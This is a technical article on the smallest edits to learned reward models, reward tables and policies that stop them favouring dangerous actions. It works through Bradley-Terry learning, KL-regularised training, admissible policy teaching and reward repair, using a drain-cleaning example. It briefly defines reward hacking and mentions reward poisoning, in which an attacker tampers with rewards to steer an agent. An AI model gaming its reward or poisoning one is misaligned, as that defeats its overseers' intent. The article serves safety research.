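# Minimal edits that remove unsafe preferences from learned reward models and policies

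## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and what counts as a small edit

A reward model is a learned function that gives behaviour a single score. Developers use it to train a policy, the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions or responses. Training adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns higher scores. The reward model often learns from pairwise comparisons. People judge which of two behaviours is better, many thousands of times, and a network learns to give the preferred behaviours higher scores. Because the reward function is learned rather than written by hand, developers can't check it for mistakes by reading it.

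A reward model has an unsafe preference when it scores a dangerous action above an acceptable alternative. A policy trained on those scores will tend to choose the dangerous action. A minimal edit is the smallest change that corrects the ranking. The edit can change the reward, the reward model's weights or the policy, and what counts as "smallest" depends on which of these one measures.

### States, actions and returns

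The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that this action leads to state $s'$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

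$$R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma R(s_2,a_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_3,a_3) + \dots$$

An optimal policy maximizes expected return, which includes later rewards. One wrong reward can therefore change choices in many earlier states from which the policy can reach that reward.

Language models fit the same frame in a much simpler form. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, each episode ends after one response, so the return is just that response's score.

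### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from pairwise comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked the clip they preferred in each pair. One network learned to give the preferred clips a higher total reward, while a second network, the policy, trained on that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

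The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_A$ and $y_B$ with scores $r(x,y_A)$ and $r(x,y_B)$, it gives the probability that a person prefers $y_A$ as

$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. The formula alone implies that raters almost never err when the gap is wide. Because people do sometimes err in these cases, Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

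Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a comparison in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Frye and Feige (2019) note in *PARENTING* that inferring a reward from preferences can be ambiguous.

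Most reward models for language start life as language models. The network reads the prompt and the response and produces an internal vector $h$, typically a few thousand numbers long. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which turns that vector into predictions of the next word, and had the network output one number instead. The replacement layer is the reward head, and it is linear:

$$r = w \cdot h.$$

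Here $w$ is a vector of weights with the same length as $h$. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts the same kind of linear head on a 72-billion-parameter model, so the design is still used in newer models. Because the head is linear, an edit that adds $\delta$ to $w$ and leaves the rest of the network alone changes the score of every response by exactly $\delta \cdot h$.

### From scores to a policy

Developers rarely let a policy chase the score without restraint. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model as it stood before this stage, and maximise

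$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. They also give the policy that maximises this objective:

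$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the policy is proportional to the reference policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$. For real language models, the denominator is a sum over every possible response, which would take too much computation. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum, and may not reach it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers methods that use the formula to train a policy directly on comparisons, leaving the reward implicit in the policy.

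To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain quickly. One response recommends combining two cleaning products, which would clear the blockage but also release a toxic gas. Another explains how to use a plunger and hot water. A third declines to help. The reward model scores them 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, and the reference policy is equally likely to produce each.

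| Response | Score | Reference policy | Trained policy, β = 1 | Trained policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but dangerous | 2.0 | 33.3% | 54.7% | 99.3% |
| Safe and helpful | 1.5 | 33.3% | 33.1% | 0.7% |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 33.3% | 12.2% | under 0.001% |

Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 0.5 predicts that a rater would pick the dangerous answer over the safe one 62% of the time. Training a policy with a weak KL penalty turns this slight preference into near-certainty, because training multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer over the safe one by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$, which is about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

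### How the dangerous answer comes out on top

The simplest route is a rater's mistake. Someone who does not know that the two products react will reasonably prefer the faster and more thorough answer. Raters also disagree a good deal. The ones Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds, in two datasets of human scores, that the typical annotator is inconsistent too, often giving quite different scores to prompt-response pairs that are close in meaning.

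Raters can also produce the same ranking by following their instructions correctly. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data and asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. They disclosed this choice and left the harder design decisions to later work. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a related finding, that the clinical answers people prefer do not reliably rate well for safety.

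Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, looked for such problems in two public datasets that developers use for safety training. They had GPT-4o-mini judge each response safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the winning responses were unsafe, because raters had picked the less bad of two bad answers. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the losing responses were safe, because responses there often lost for being less helpful. For example, when one HH-RLHF prompt asked for a senator's home address, the response that went along with the request beat the refusal.

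These percentages are weaker evidence of reversed labels than they seem, because in most of the pairs both responses are unsafe or both are safe. The filtering figures imply that an unsafe response beat a safe one in only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 1.8% of HH-RLHF pairs. These shares are rough, since the judge matched human annotators on 93% of a separate sample and mostly erred by labeling unsafe answers as safe. The bigger problem is that few pairs teach a preference for safe responses over unsafe ones. A safe response beats an unsafe one in just 16.0% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8.0% of HH-RLHF pairs.

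Statistical checks for bad labels will not necessarily find labels that reward the milder of two dangerous answers, because such labels can be very consistent. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program that flags suspect labels to check five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, the lowest share, and up to 47.77% in the others.

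The remaining case is a gap in the data, where no rater made an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a standard problem of preference learning: a policy in training may produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training set. In the drain example, the comparisons may include many household questions in which the detailed, confident answer won, but none about mixing chemicals. The head $w$ then puts weight on whatever part of $h$ tracks detail and confidence, and the dangerous answer is very detailed and confident.

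### Where to correct it, and how to measure the change

One can go back to the comparison data, relabel the bad pair or add new ones, and train everything again. This leaves the actual scores to chance to some degree, since a few new comparisons among tens of thousands may not be enough to reverse a ranking. One can instead change the reward values, lowering the score of the dangerous response and touching nothing else. That is easy when the reward is a table with an entry for each state and action. It is also possible to add a correction on top of an existing reward, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. (Reward hacking means gaining high scores through errors in the reward instead of doing what was wanted.)

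A neural reward model has no such table, so changing its scores from within requires changing its weights, either in the head or in the layers below. The policy then needs training on the corrected model. Editing the policy's weights directly takes effect at once without this training, but it does not fix any separate reward model.

Researchers measure the size of a correction in four main ways. Banihashem and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between the old reward and the new one, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all states and actions. If only two scores change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the edit has size 0.5. This measure doesn't account for how often the policy visits the changed states.

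The same distance can be applied to weights, or, more simply, we can count how many weights have changed. Both are easy to compute but are poor measures of an edit's consequences. The reward head is a tiny fraction of a large model, but every score depends on it, so editing it to change the scores of answers about drain cleaners can also change the scores of poems or computer code.

KL divergence compares behaviours directly, and it gives most weight to responses the policy often produces. In the drain example, the policy trained with $\beta = 1$ has a divergence of 0.15 from the reference, and the one trained with $\beta = 0.1$ has a divergence of 1.06. To measure an edit, we would compare the policy before and after it.

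The remaining measure is the number of other rankings altered, which comes closest to what people mean by a side effect. In *HARVE*, a method for editing reward heads, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) report the edited model's ranking accuracy separately for the categories they meant to fix and for those they did not. Like any raw count, ranking accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are benign or even useful once a policy trains on the reward. Its weighted versions of ranking accuracy usually predict the trained model's performance better, though the correlation can still be weak.

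The measures can disagree completely. Adding 10 to all three scores in the drain example moves the reward a Euclidean distance of 17.3 but changes neither the rankings nor the policy trained on the scores. Calling an edit "minimal" therefore tells the reader very little without also stating which measure is used and whether it tracks the harm one wants to avoid.

### Why edit at all

Gathering better comparisons and retraining, the obvious alternative to a small edit, is expensive. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, and their reward model's dataset covered some 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine responses to rank. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on corrective data is hard to repeat for each newly discovered flaw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar argument about hand-written rewards for control tasks. Such a reward can lead to very poor behaviour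 yet need correcting on only a few transitions, so learning a new one from preferences wastes most of the effort.

Further training can also damage what already works. Ouyang and colleagues' policy got worse at reading comprehension and at translating French when they trained it on the reward model, and they had to mix in some of the original training to recover most of the loss. But an edit repairs only a flaw that somebody has found and can describe, while better data might also fix flaws that nobody has noticed.

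Changing a trained network so that it gives a specified new output on chosen inputs, while its outputs elsewhere stay as they were, goes by the name of model editing. The term is best known from work on correcting single facts in language models, such as the name of a country's president. A good edit has to take effect on the chosen input, carry over to rewordings of it, and leave unrelated inputs alone. For a reward model the thing to correct is an order between two scores, so many different outputs would count as a success. The safe response must outscore the dangerous one by some chosen margin $m$, and if only the head changes, to $w'$, that requirement is one linear inequality:

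$$w' \cdot (h_{\text{safe}} - h_{\text{dangerous}}) \ge m.$$

In the drain example the left-hand side, before any edit, is −0.5.

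## Theory: the smallest change of reward or behaviour that rules out an action

The drain example requires reversing a ranking, which is easiest to analyse when the reward is a table and the designer may change any entry. In the version that Banihashem and colleagues analysed, the designer has a reward that already describes the task and a list of actions that the agent must not take in certain states. The designer looks for the smallest change to the reward that steers the agent away from those actions. They call this problem admissible policy teaching, and it grew out of research on reward poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a reward to make an agent follow a policy the attacker has chosen.

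### The optimisation problem

Write $\bar R$ for the original reward and $R$ for the edited one. The score of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which one can also write as a weighted sum over states:

$$\rho^{\pi,R} = \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\, R(s,\pi(s)).$$

The weight $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the fraction of (discounted) time that the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, so the weights add up to 1. Policies here are deterministic, so they always take the same action in a given state. A policy is admissible if it takes a permitted action in every state it visits, regardless of what it would do in states it never reaches.

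The designer then solves

$$\min_R \;\max_{\pi \in \mathrm{OPT}^\epsilon(R)} \;\|\bar R - R\|_2 - \lambda\, \rho^{\pi,\bar R} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{OPT}^\epsilon(R) \subseteq \Pi^{\mathrm{adm}}.$$

Here $\|\bar R - R\|_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two reward tables, $\Pi^{\mathrm{adm}}$ is the set of admissible policies, and $\mathrm{OPT}^\epsilon(R)$ is the set of policies that score less than $\epsilon$ below the best possible score under the edited reward. The constraint requires every near-optimal policy to be admissible. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight the designer gives to performance on the original task, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the size of the edit counts. The inner maximum covers the worst case, in which the agent picks the near-optimal policy that does worst on the original task.

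The margin $\epsilon$ allows for imperfect training. An agent that falls short of the best score by less than $\epsilon$ will still avoid the forbidden actions, but one that falls short by $\epsilon$ or more may not. A solution exists whenever there is at least one admissible policy, because the designer can always raise the reward for following that policy enough that the agent follows it.

### A closed form when actions do not affect later states

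The problem is much simpler if the agent's action does not affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. This is the case for a language model that answers unrelated prompts, since its answer to one user does not determine what the next user asks.

For this case, Banihashem and colleagues solve a slightly stricter problem, in which the designer picks one permitted action $a^*$ in each state and gives it a higher reward than every other action, including the other permitted ones. A policy that takes $a$ instead of $a^*$ in a single state $s$ loses $\mu(s)\,[R(s,a^*) - R(s,a)]$. This loss must be at least $\epsilon$, so the reward for $a^*$ must exceed the reward for each alternative by at least $\epsilon/\mu(s)$.

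To find the cheapest way to create that lead, let $x$ be the highest reward that any alternative may keep. Alternatives above $x$ come down to $x$, those below it stay where they are, and the chosen action moves to $x + \epsilon/\mu(s)$. The squared size of the edit in this state is

$$\Big(x + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)} - \bar R(s,a^*)\Big)^2 + \sum_{a \ne a^*} \Big(\big[\bar R(s,a) - x\big]^+\Big)^2,$$

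where $[z]^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives the equation in their Theorem 2:

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \big[\bar R(s,a) - x\big]^+ = x - \bar R(s,a^*) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)}.$$

The left side is the total amount by which the alternatives fall, and the right side is the amount by which the chosen action rises. As $x$ grows, the left side decreases and the right side increases, so exactly one $x$ solves the equation. If the chosen action already leads by enough, the solution changes nothing in that state.

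In the drain example, the dangerous response scores 2.0, the safe one 1.5 and the refusal 0.5. Take a state weight of 1 and a margin of 0.1, and let the safe response be the chosen action. The equation becomes

$$[2.0 - x]^+ + [0.5 - x]^+ = x - 1.4,$$

and its solution is $x = 1.7$. The dangerous response falls from 2.0 to 1.7, the safe one rises from 1.5 to 1.8, and the refusal stays at 0.5. The cost is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$. The more obvious repair is to leave the safe response alone and lower the dangerous one to 1.4, but this costs 0.60. Both edits create the same lead. Euclidean distance penalises large individual changes, so it favours splitting the work between two entries.

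The size of the edit also depends on which permitted action it promotes. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the smallest edit always promotes the one with the highest original reward. If an edit promotes a lower-reward action instead, the designer can swap the edited rewards of the two actions without making the edit larger. In the drain example, promoting the refusal would take an edit of size 1.16, nearly three times the size needed to promote the safe answer, because the refusal's original reward is much lower.

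A state weight of 1 is unrealistic for a language model because it means every user asks about drains. If one prompt in a thousand is about drains, the required lead is 0.1/0.001, or 100 points, and the closed form puts the safe response at 68 and both of the others at −32. The refusal is permitted, and it falls by 32.5 points only because the stricter problem requires the chosen action to beat permitted alternatives too. In the original problem with $\lambda = 0$, the refusal can stay at 0.5 while the safe response goes to 51.75 and the dangerous one to −48.25.

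These numbers are huge because $\epsilon$ measures a loss in the policy's overall score, to which a rare prompt contributes very little. A designer who cares about a rare but serious mistake would do better to set the required lead separately for each state, as with the earlier margin $m$.

### Changing a ranking and changing a probability

After the edit, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will never recommend the toxic mixture. Language models usually sample their responses, so a response with the second-highest score can still be common. Under the KL-regularised optimum given earlier, if the safe response leads by $m$, the odds are

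$$\frac{\pi(\text{dangerous})}{\pi(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{dangerous})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})}\; e^{-m/\beta}.$$

With equal reference probabilities and a reward lead of 0.1 for the safe response, the dangerous response is 0.37 times as likely as the safe one when $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.90 times as likely when $\beta = 1$. With the refusal included, the edit lowers the dangerous response's share from 99.3% to 26.9% at $\beta = 0.1$, but only from 54.7% to 41.6% at $\beta = 1$.

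Some definitions of safety don't account for this difference. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating policies without losing their safety, counts a policy as safe if its greedy choice, the most probable action, is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. The edited drain policy meets that definition at $\beta = 1$, even though a model that samples from it would give about two users in five the dangerous answer. The definition makes sense for a controller that acts greedily, as *SafeAdapt* assumes.

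To make the dangerous response at most $1/k$ times as likely as the safe one, the lead must be at least

$$m = \beta\left[\ln k + \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{dangerous})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})}\right].$$

For $k = 1000$ and equal reference probabilities, the required lead is 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.9 at $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy is ten times as likely to give the dangerous answer as the safe one, the lead must be $2.3\beta$ larger. No finite lead brings the probability of the dangerous answer to zero. At $\beta = 1$ and with equal reference probabilities, the smallest edit that achieves the thousandfold reduction has size 5.2, about twelve times the size of the edit that only reverses the ranking.

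So a small $\beta$, which makes an uncorrected flaw much worse, also makes a corrected one cheaper to suppress.

### When actions have consequences

In most control tasks an action also determines where the agent goes next, so the designer has to account for everything that follows from it. The standard measure of this is the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A dangerous action stops being optimal once its Q-value falls below that of some permitted action.

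The bluntest way to arrange this is a penalty on unsafe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the penalty must be. In its setting, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step. Rewards elsewhere lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps, whatever the agent does afterwards. At best, then, the agent collects $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ forever after. An agent that stays safe collects at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

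$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

If rewards run from −1 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ must exceed 4.7 when disaster is at most 10 steps away and 387 when it may be up to 50 steps away. Discounting reduces the weight of a distant disaster, so the penalty must be much larger to compensate.

A bound that covers every environment of this kind will usually be larger than a particular environment needs. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that works, and illustrates the search with a four-state example. The agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, and receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary step. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also only 1, the optimal policy goes straight into it. In the simplest version of the example, any penalty above 2 sends the agent to the goal. The agent may also get stuck in a state along the way,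 receiving −1 for each step there. The penalty must then be large enough that the agent doesn't prefer the unsafe state to waiting.

*ROSARL* defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. In an unpredictable environment, that minimum may be well above zero.

### Why forbidding actions is harder than forcing a policy

A penalty only lowers rewards at unsafe states. In admissible policy teaching, the designer can also raise rewards along a safe route, which can make the edit smaller but makes the smallest edit hard to find.

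Forcing one given policy is still tractable. In every state the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value must exceed that of each alternative by a margin. Because the policy is fixed, these requirements are linear constraints on rewards and values, and minimising a Euclidean distance under linear constraints is a standard convex problem. Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient algorithm of this type and bound how much larger its edit can be than the smallest one.

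Forbidding some actions leaves open which admissible policy the agent should follow. With twenty states and three permitted actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion admissible policies. Each is optimal for its own convex set of rewards, and the designer wants the point nearest to $\bar R$ in the union of these sets, which is generally not convex. Permitting more policies never makes the smallest edit larger, but it adds more sets to search.

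Their Theorem 1 shows that no clever search gets round this in the worst case. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, and with $\lambda = 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose smallest edit has size at most $\xi$ from problems whose smallest edit is larger than

$$\xi \cdot \sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-p}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an edit within that factor of the smallest. Since $p$ can be as small as one likes, the factor is close to the square root of the number of entries in the reward table, or about 100 for a table with 10,000 entries. The theorem concerns the hardest problems as tables grow, so an algorithm may still do very well on an ordinary one.

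The proof turns exact cover by 3-sets, a problem known to be hard, into a reward-editing problem. Exact cover by 3-sets gives $3k$ items and a list of triples, and asks for $k$ triples that cover every item exactly once. Each item becomes a state with a forbidden action, and the permitted actions in that state beat the forbidden one by slightly less than the required margin. The permitted actions lead to states representing the triples that contain the item, so raising the reward of a triple's state by 1 achieves the required margin for all three of its items.

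One further state stops the designer from raising the reward of every triple. It has a forbidden action that leads to a random triple, so each raise makes that action more attractive, and the designer can make only $k$ raises before it becomes too attractive. If an exact cover exists, $k$ raises are enough and the edit has size $\sqrt{k}$. If none exists, the designer must change other rewards, and the construction contains so many copies of these that the edit becomes much larger.

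### How large the smallest edit can be

For general problems, Banihashem and colleagues use the stricter version from the closed form, in which they choose an admissible policy and force it. Any solution also satisfies the original requirement, and its objective exceeds the best achievable by at most $(\epsilon/\mu_{\min})\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero weight that any deterministic policy gives to a state. The stricter version is equally hard in the worst case, but it replaces a search over reward tables with a search over policies, which is easier to organise.

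They also give bounds that a computer can evaluate quickly. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy when nothing is off limits, and let $\Phi$ be the size of the edit plus $\lambda$ times the loss in original score relative to $\pi^*$. Theorem 3 bounds $\Phi$ through $\Delta_\rho$, the difference in original score between $\pi^*$ and the best admissible policy:

$$\left(\lambda + \tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\right)\Delta_\rho \;\le\; \Phi \;\le\; \left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\right)\Delta_\rho + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}.$$

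Theorem 4 uses Q-values instead. For each admissible policy, find the visited state where its action falls furthest short of the best action's Q-value. $\Delta_Q$ is the smallest such worst shortfall that any admissible policy achieves, and

$$\left(\lambda\mu_{\min} + \tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\right)\Delta_Q \;\le\; \Phi \;\le\; \left(\lambda + \sqrt{|S|}\right)\Delta_Q + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}.$$

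The factor $(1-\gamma)/2$ comes from a limit on how far a reward change can move Q-values. If no reward entry changes by more than $c$, no optimal Q-value changes by more than $c/(1-\gamma)$. One action's Q-value can rise while another's falls, so the gap between them can shrink by at most $2c/(1-\gamma)$. Closing a gap of $\Delta$ therefore requires changing at least one entry by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$. The upper bounds come from an explicit edit that raises the reward of each target action by exactly its shortfall and lowers the rewards of the alternatives to create the margin.

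These ranges are wide. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a generous $\mu_{\min}$ of 0.01, Theorem 3 puts $\Phi$ between $1.05\,\Delta_\rho$ and $101\,\Delta_\rho + 200$. The lower bound is more useful because it shows that $\Phi$ must be large if avoiding the forbidden actions greatly reduces the agent's performance on the original task. The upper bound is too loose to guarantee that a small edit exists.

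### A local search, and what it does in small worlds

In practice, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts with the admissible policy that scores best on the original task and computes how much the reward must change to force that policy. It then checks the states this policy visits, starting with those where the policy's action has the largest Q-value shortfall. In each state, it tentatively rules out the current action, finds the best remaining policy, and computes the reward change needed to force that one. If the objective improves, the new policy replaces the old and the search starts again. Every replacement shrinks the set of candidates, so the search must end, and the final policy is never worse on the objective than the starting one.

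They tested it in three small grid worlds with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and compared it with three alternatives: forcing $\pi^*$, forcing the best admissible policy, and forcing the policy that achieves $\Delta_Q$. The table leaves out the first alternative because $\pi^*$ takes forbidden actions in all three worlds. The values below are the size of the edit minus the agent's score on the original task, so lower is better.

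| Environment | Best admissible policy | Policy achieving $\Delta_Q$ | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff world, the cells along the edge are off limits. The local search keeps the best admissible policy, which takes a longer path to the goal. The policy based on $\Delta_Q$ avoids the cliff too, but only by stepping back and forth forever between the start and the cell below it.

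The action-hacking world has goals worth 50, 10 and 5. The designer expects that someone may hijack the action leading to the goal worth 50, and so rules it out. Of the two goals left, the local search steers the agent to the one worth 5, because this takes a smaller change in the reward. In the grass world, the agent earns extra reward by walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The best admissible policy goes round the grass to the same goal as before. The local search sends the agent to a different goal, where it earns less, again because this takes a smaller change in the reward.

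These are good solutions to the problem as stated, but a designer might still reject them because a small change in the reward has greatly changed what the agent does, well beyond keeping it off the grass. Raising $\lambda$ gives more weight to the original task, but someone has to choose its value. The search also needs a table of rewards and a known model of the environment, so it can't be used directly on a neural reward model.

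### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

Ghosh, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, measure the size of a correction by how much it changes behaviour. Their rewards come from demonstrations, not pairwise comparisons. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be likely. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, $\Theta \cdot f(s)$, and the probability of a trajectory $U$, a whole sequence of states and actions, is

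$$P(U) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \Theta \cdot f(s_i)\Big)\prod_i P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The designer then writes rules in formal logic, such as a rule that the car must never hit the van. Let $\phi_l(U)$ be 1 if trajectory $U$ obeys rule $l$ and 0 if it breaks it. Reward Repair looks for a new distribution $Q$ over trajectories that stays close to $P$ in KL divergence and pays a price $\eta_l$ for breaking rule $l$:

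$$\min_Q \; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \sum_l \eta_l\, \mathbb{E}_Q\big[1-\phi_l(U)\big].$$

Ghosh and colleagues write this with slack variables and an extra constant, but it comes to the same problem once the prices absorb the constant. To solve it, add a multiplier $\nu$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $Q(U)$ to zero:

$$\ln\frac{Q(U)}{P(U)} + 1 + \sum_l \eta_l\,[1-\phi_l(U)] + \nu = 0.$$

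Rearranging gives

$$Q(U) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,P(U)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_l \eta_l\,[1-\phi_l(U)]\Big).$$

A trajectory that obeys every rule keeps its old probability, apart from a normalising factor that all trajectories share. Breaking rule $l$ multiplies the probability by $e^{-\eta_l}$. As the penalties $\eta_l$ grow without limit, $Q$ becomes the old distribution $P$ restricted to trajectories that obey the rules, and its divergence from $P$ is $-\ln$ of the probability of obeying them under $P$.

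Suppose a model gives the dangerous, safe and refusing answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under an absolute rule against the dangerous answer, these become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The cost is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

A finite reward penalty of 3 would leave the dangerous answer with a probability of 4.7%, and the edited policy would have a KL divergence of 0.50 nats from the original. Whether the penalty is finite or infinite, the safe answer remains one and a half times as likely as the refusal.

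### From repaired probabilities back to a reward

The repaired distribution describes behaviour, but a developer who wants to train a policy still needs a reward that produces it. This reward is easy to find for single responses under a KL penalty, because multiplying a response's probability by $e^{-\eta}$ before renormalising is the same as subtracting $\beta\eta$ from its score. Making the probability exactly zero would require subtracting an infinite amount.

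For trajectories, Ghosh and colleagues estimate a new reward $R'$ from the repaired transition probabilities. They prove which $Q$ is best but give no matching guarantee for $R'$, which may fail to reproduce $Q$ for several reasons. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features, which may not be able to represent $Q$. A rule such as "return to the right lane after overtaking" can depend on the whole history, while the reward depends only on the current state. For rules in first-order logic, they suggest sampling trajectories to approximate the full set, which adds error. Their overall procedure sensibly checks the repaired model against the rule before accepting it.

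Their case study on Reward Repair concerns a car that must overtake a van. The states S0 to S4 lie along the right lane and S5 to S9 along the left, with the van at S2. From one demonstration they learned the reward

$$0.38\,f_1 + 0.29\,f_2 + 1.21\,f_3,$$

where $f_1$ describes the lane, $f_2$ the distance to the nearest unsafe state, and $f_3$ whether the car has reached its target, S4. The policy that is optimal for this reward drives forward at S1, straight into the van.

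The repair carried out sought the smallest change to the three feature weights that gives moving left a higher Q-value than driving forward at S1, without using the KL projection. It raised the weight on distance from danger from 0.29 to 0.39 and left the other two unchanged. The new optimal policy changes lanes at S1.

This very small edit works, but the original policy, as printed, already moved left at S0, where the car starts. If a lane change puts the car directly alongside its old position, as the demonstration suggests, the car would never have reached S1. The original policy would then have needed no repair under the definition of Banihashem and colleagues, which ignores unvisited states. Covering S1 anyway is prudent if the car might end up there for another reason.

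The edit also changed an action that the constraint didn't cover. The repaired policy returns to the right lane at S8, where the original continued to S9. This change is harmless and matches the demonstration. It happened because the same three weights determine the reward in every state. Editing a neural network's weights can cause the same kind of side effect, with far more shared parameters involved.

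### Repairing the model or the data

Ghosh and colleagues describe two related methods. Model Repair keeps the reward and changes the transition probabilities as little as possible to make the model satisfy a rule. Data Repair removes as few training examples as possible so that a model learned from the rest satisfies the rule.

Model Repair and Data Repair were both tested on a simulated grid of nine wireless sensors, where a message had to cross the network within a set number of forwarding attempts. With a limit of 40 attempts, Model Repair succeeded by lowering two probabilities that a node ignores a message, one by 0.045 and the other by 0.04. With a limit of 19, it found no solution. Data Repair met that limit, but its solution amounts to discarding nearly all records of failed forwarding. That is reasonable if the records are faulty, but if they are accurate, the repaired model meets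 the limit while the actual network still drops messages.

Finding the minimum-cost repair is also difficult here. *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) describes an exact solution as infeasible and offers approximations. One gives an interval that contains the minimum cost. A faster one, based on sampling, gives no lower bound.

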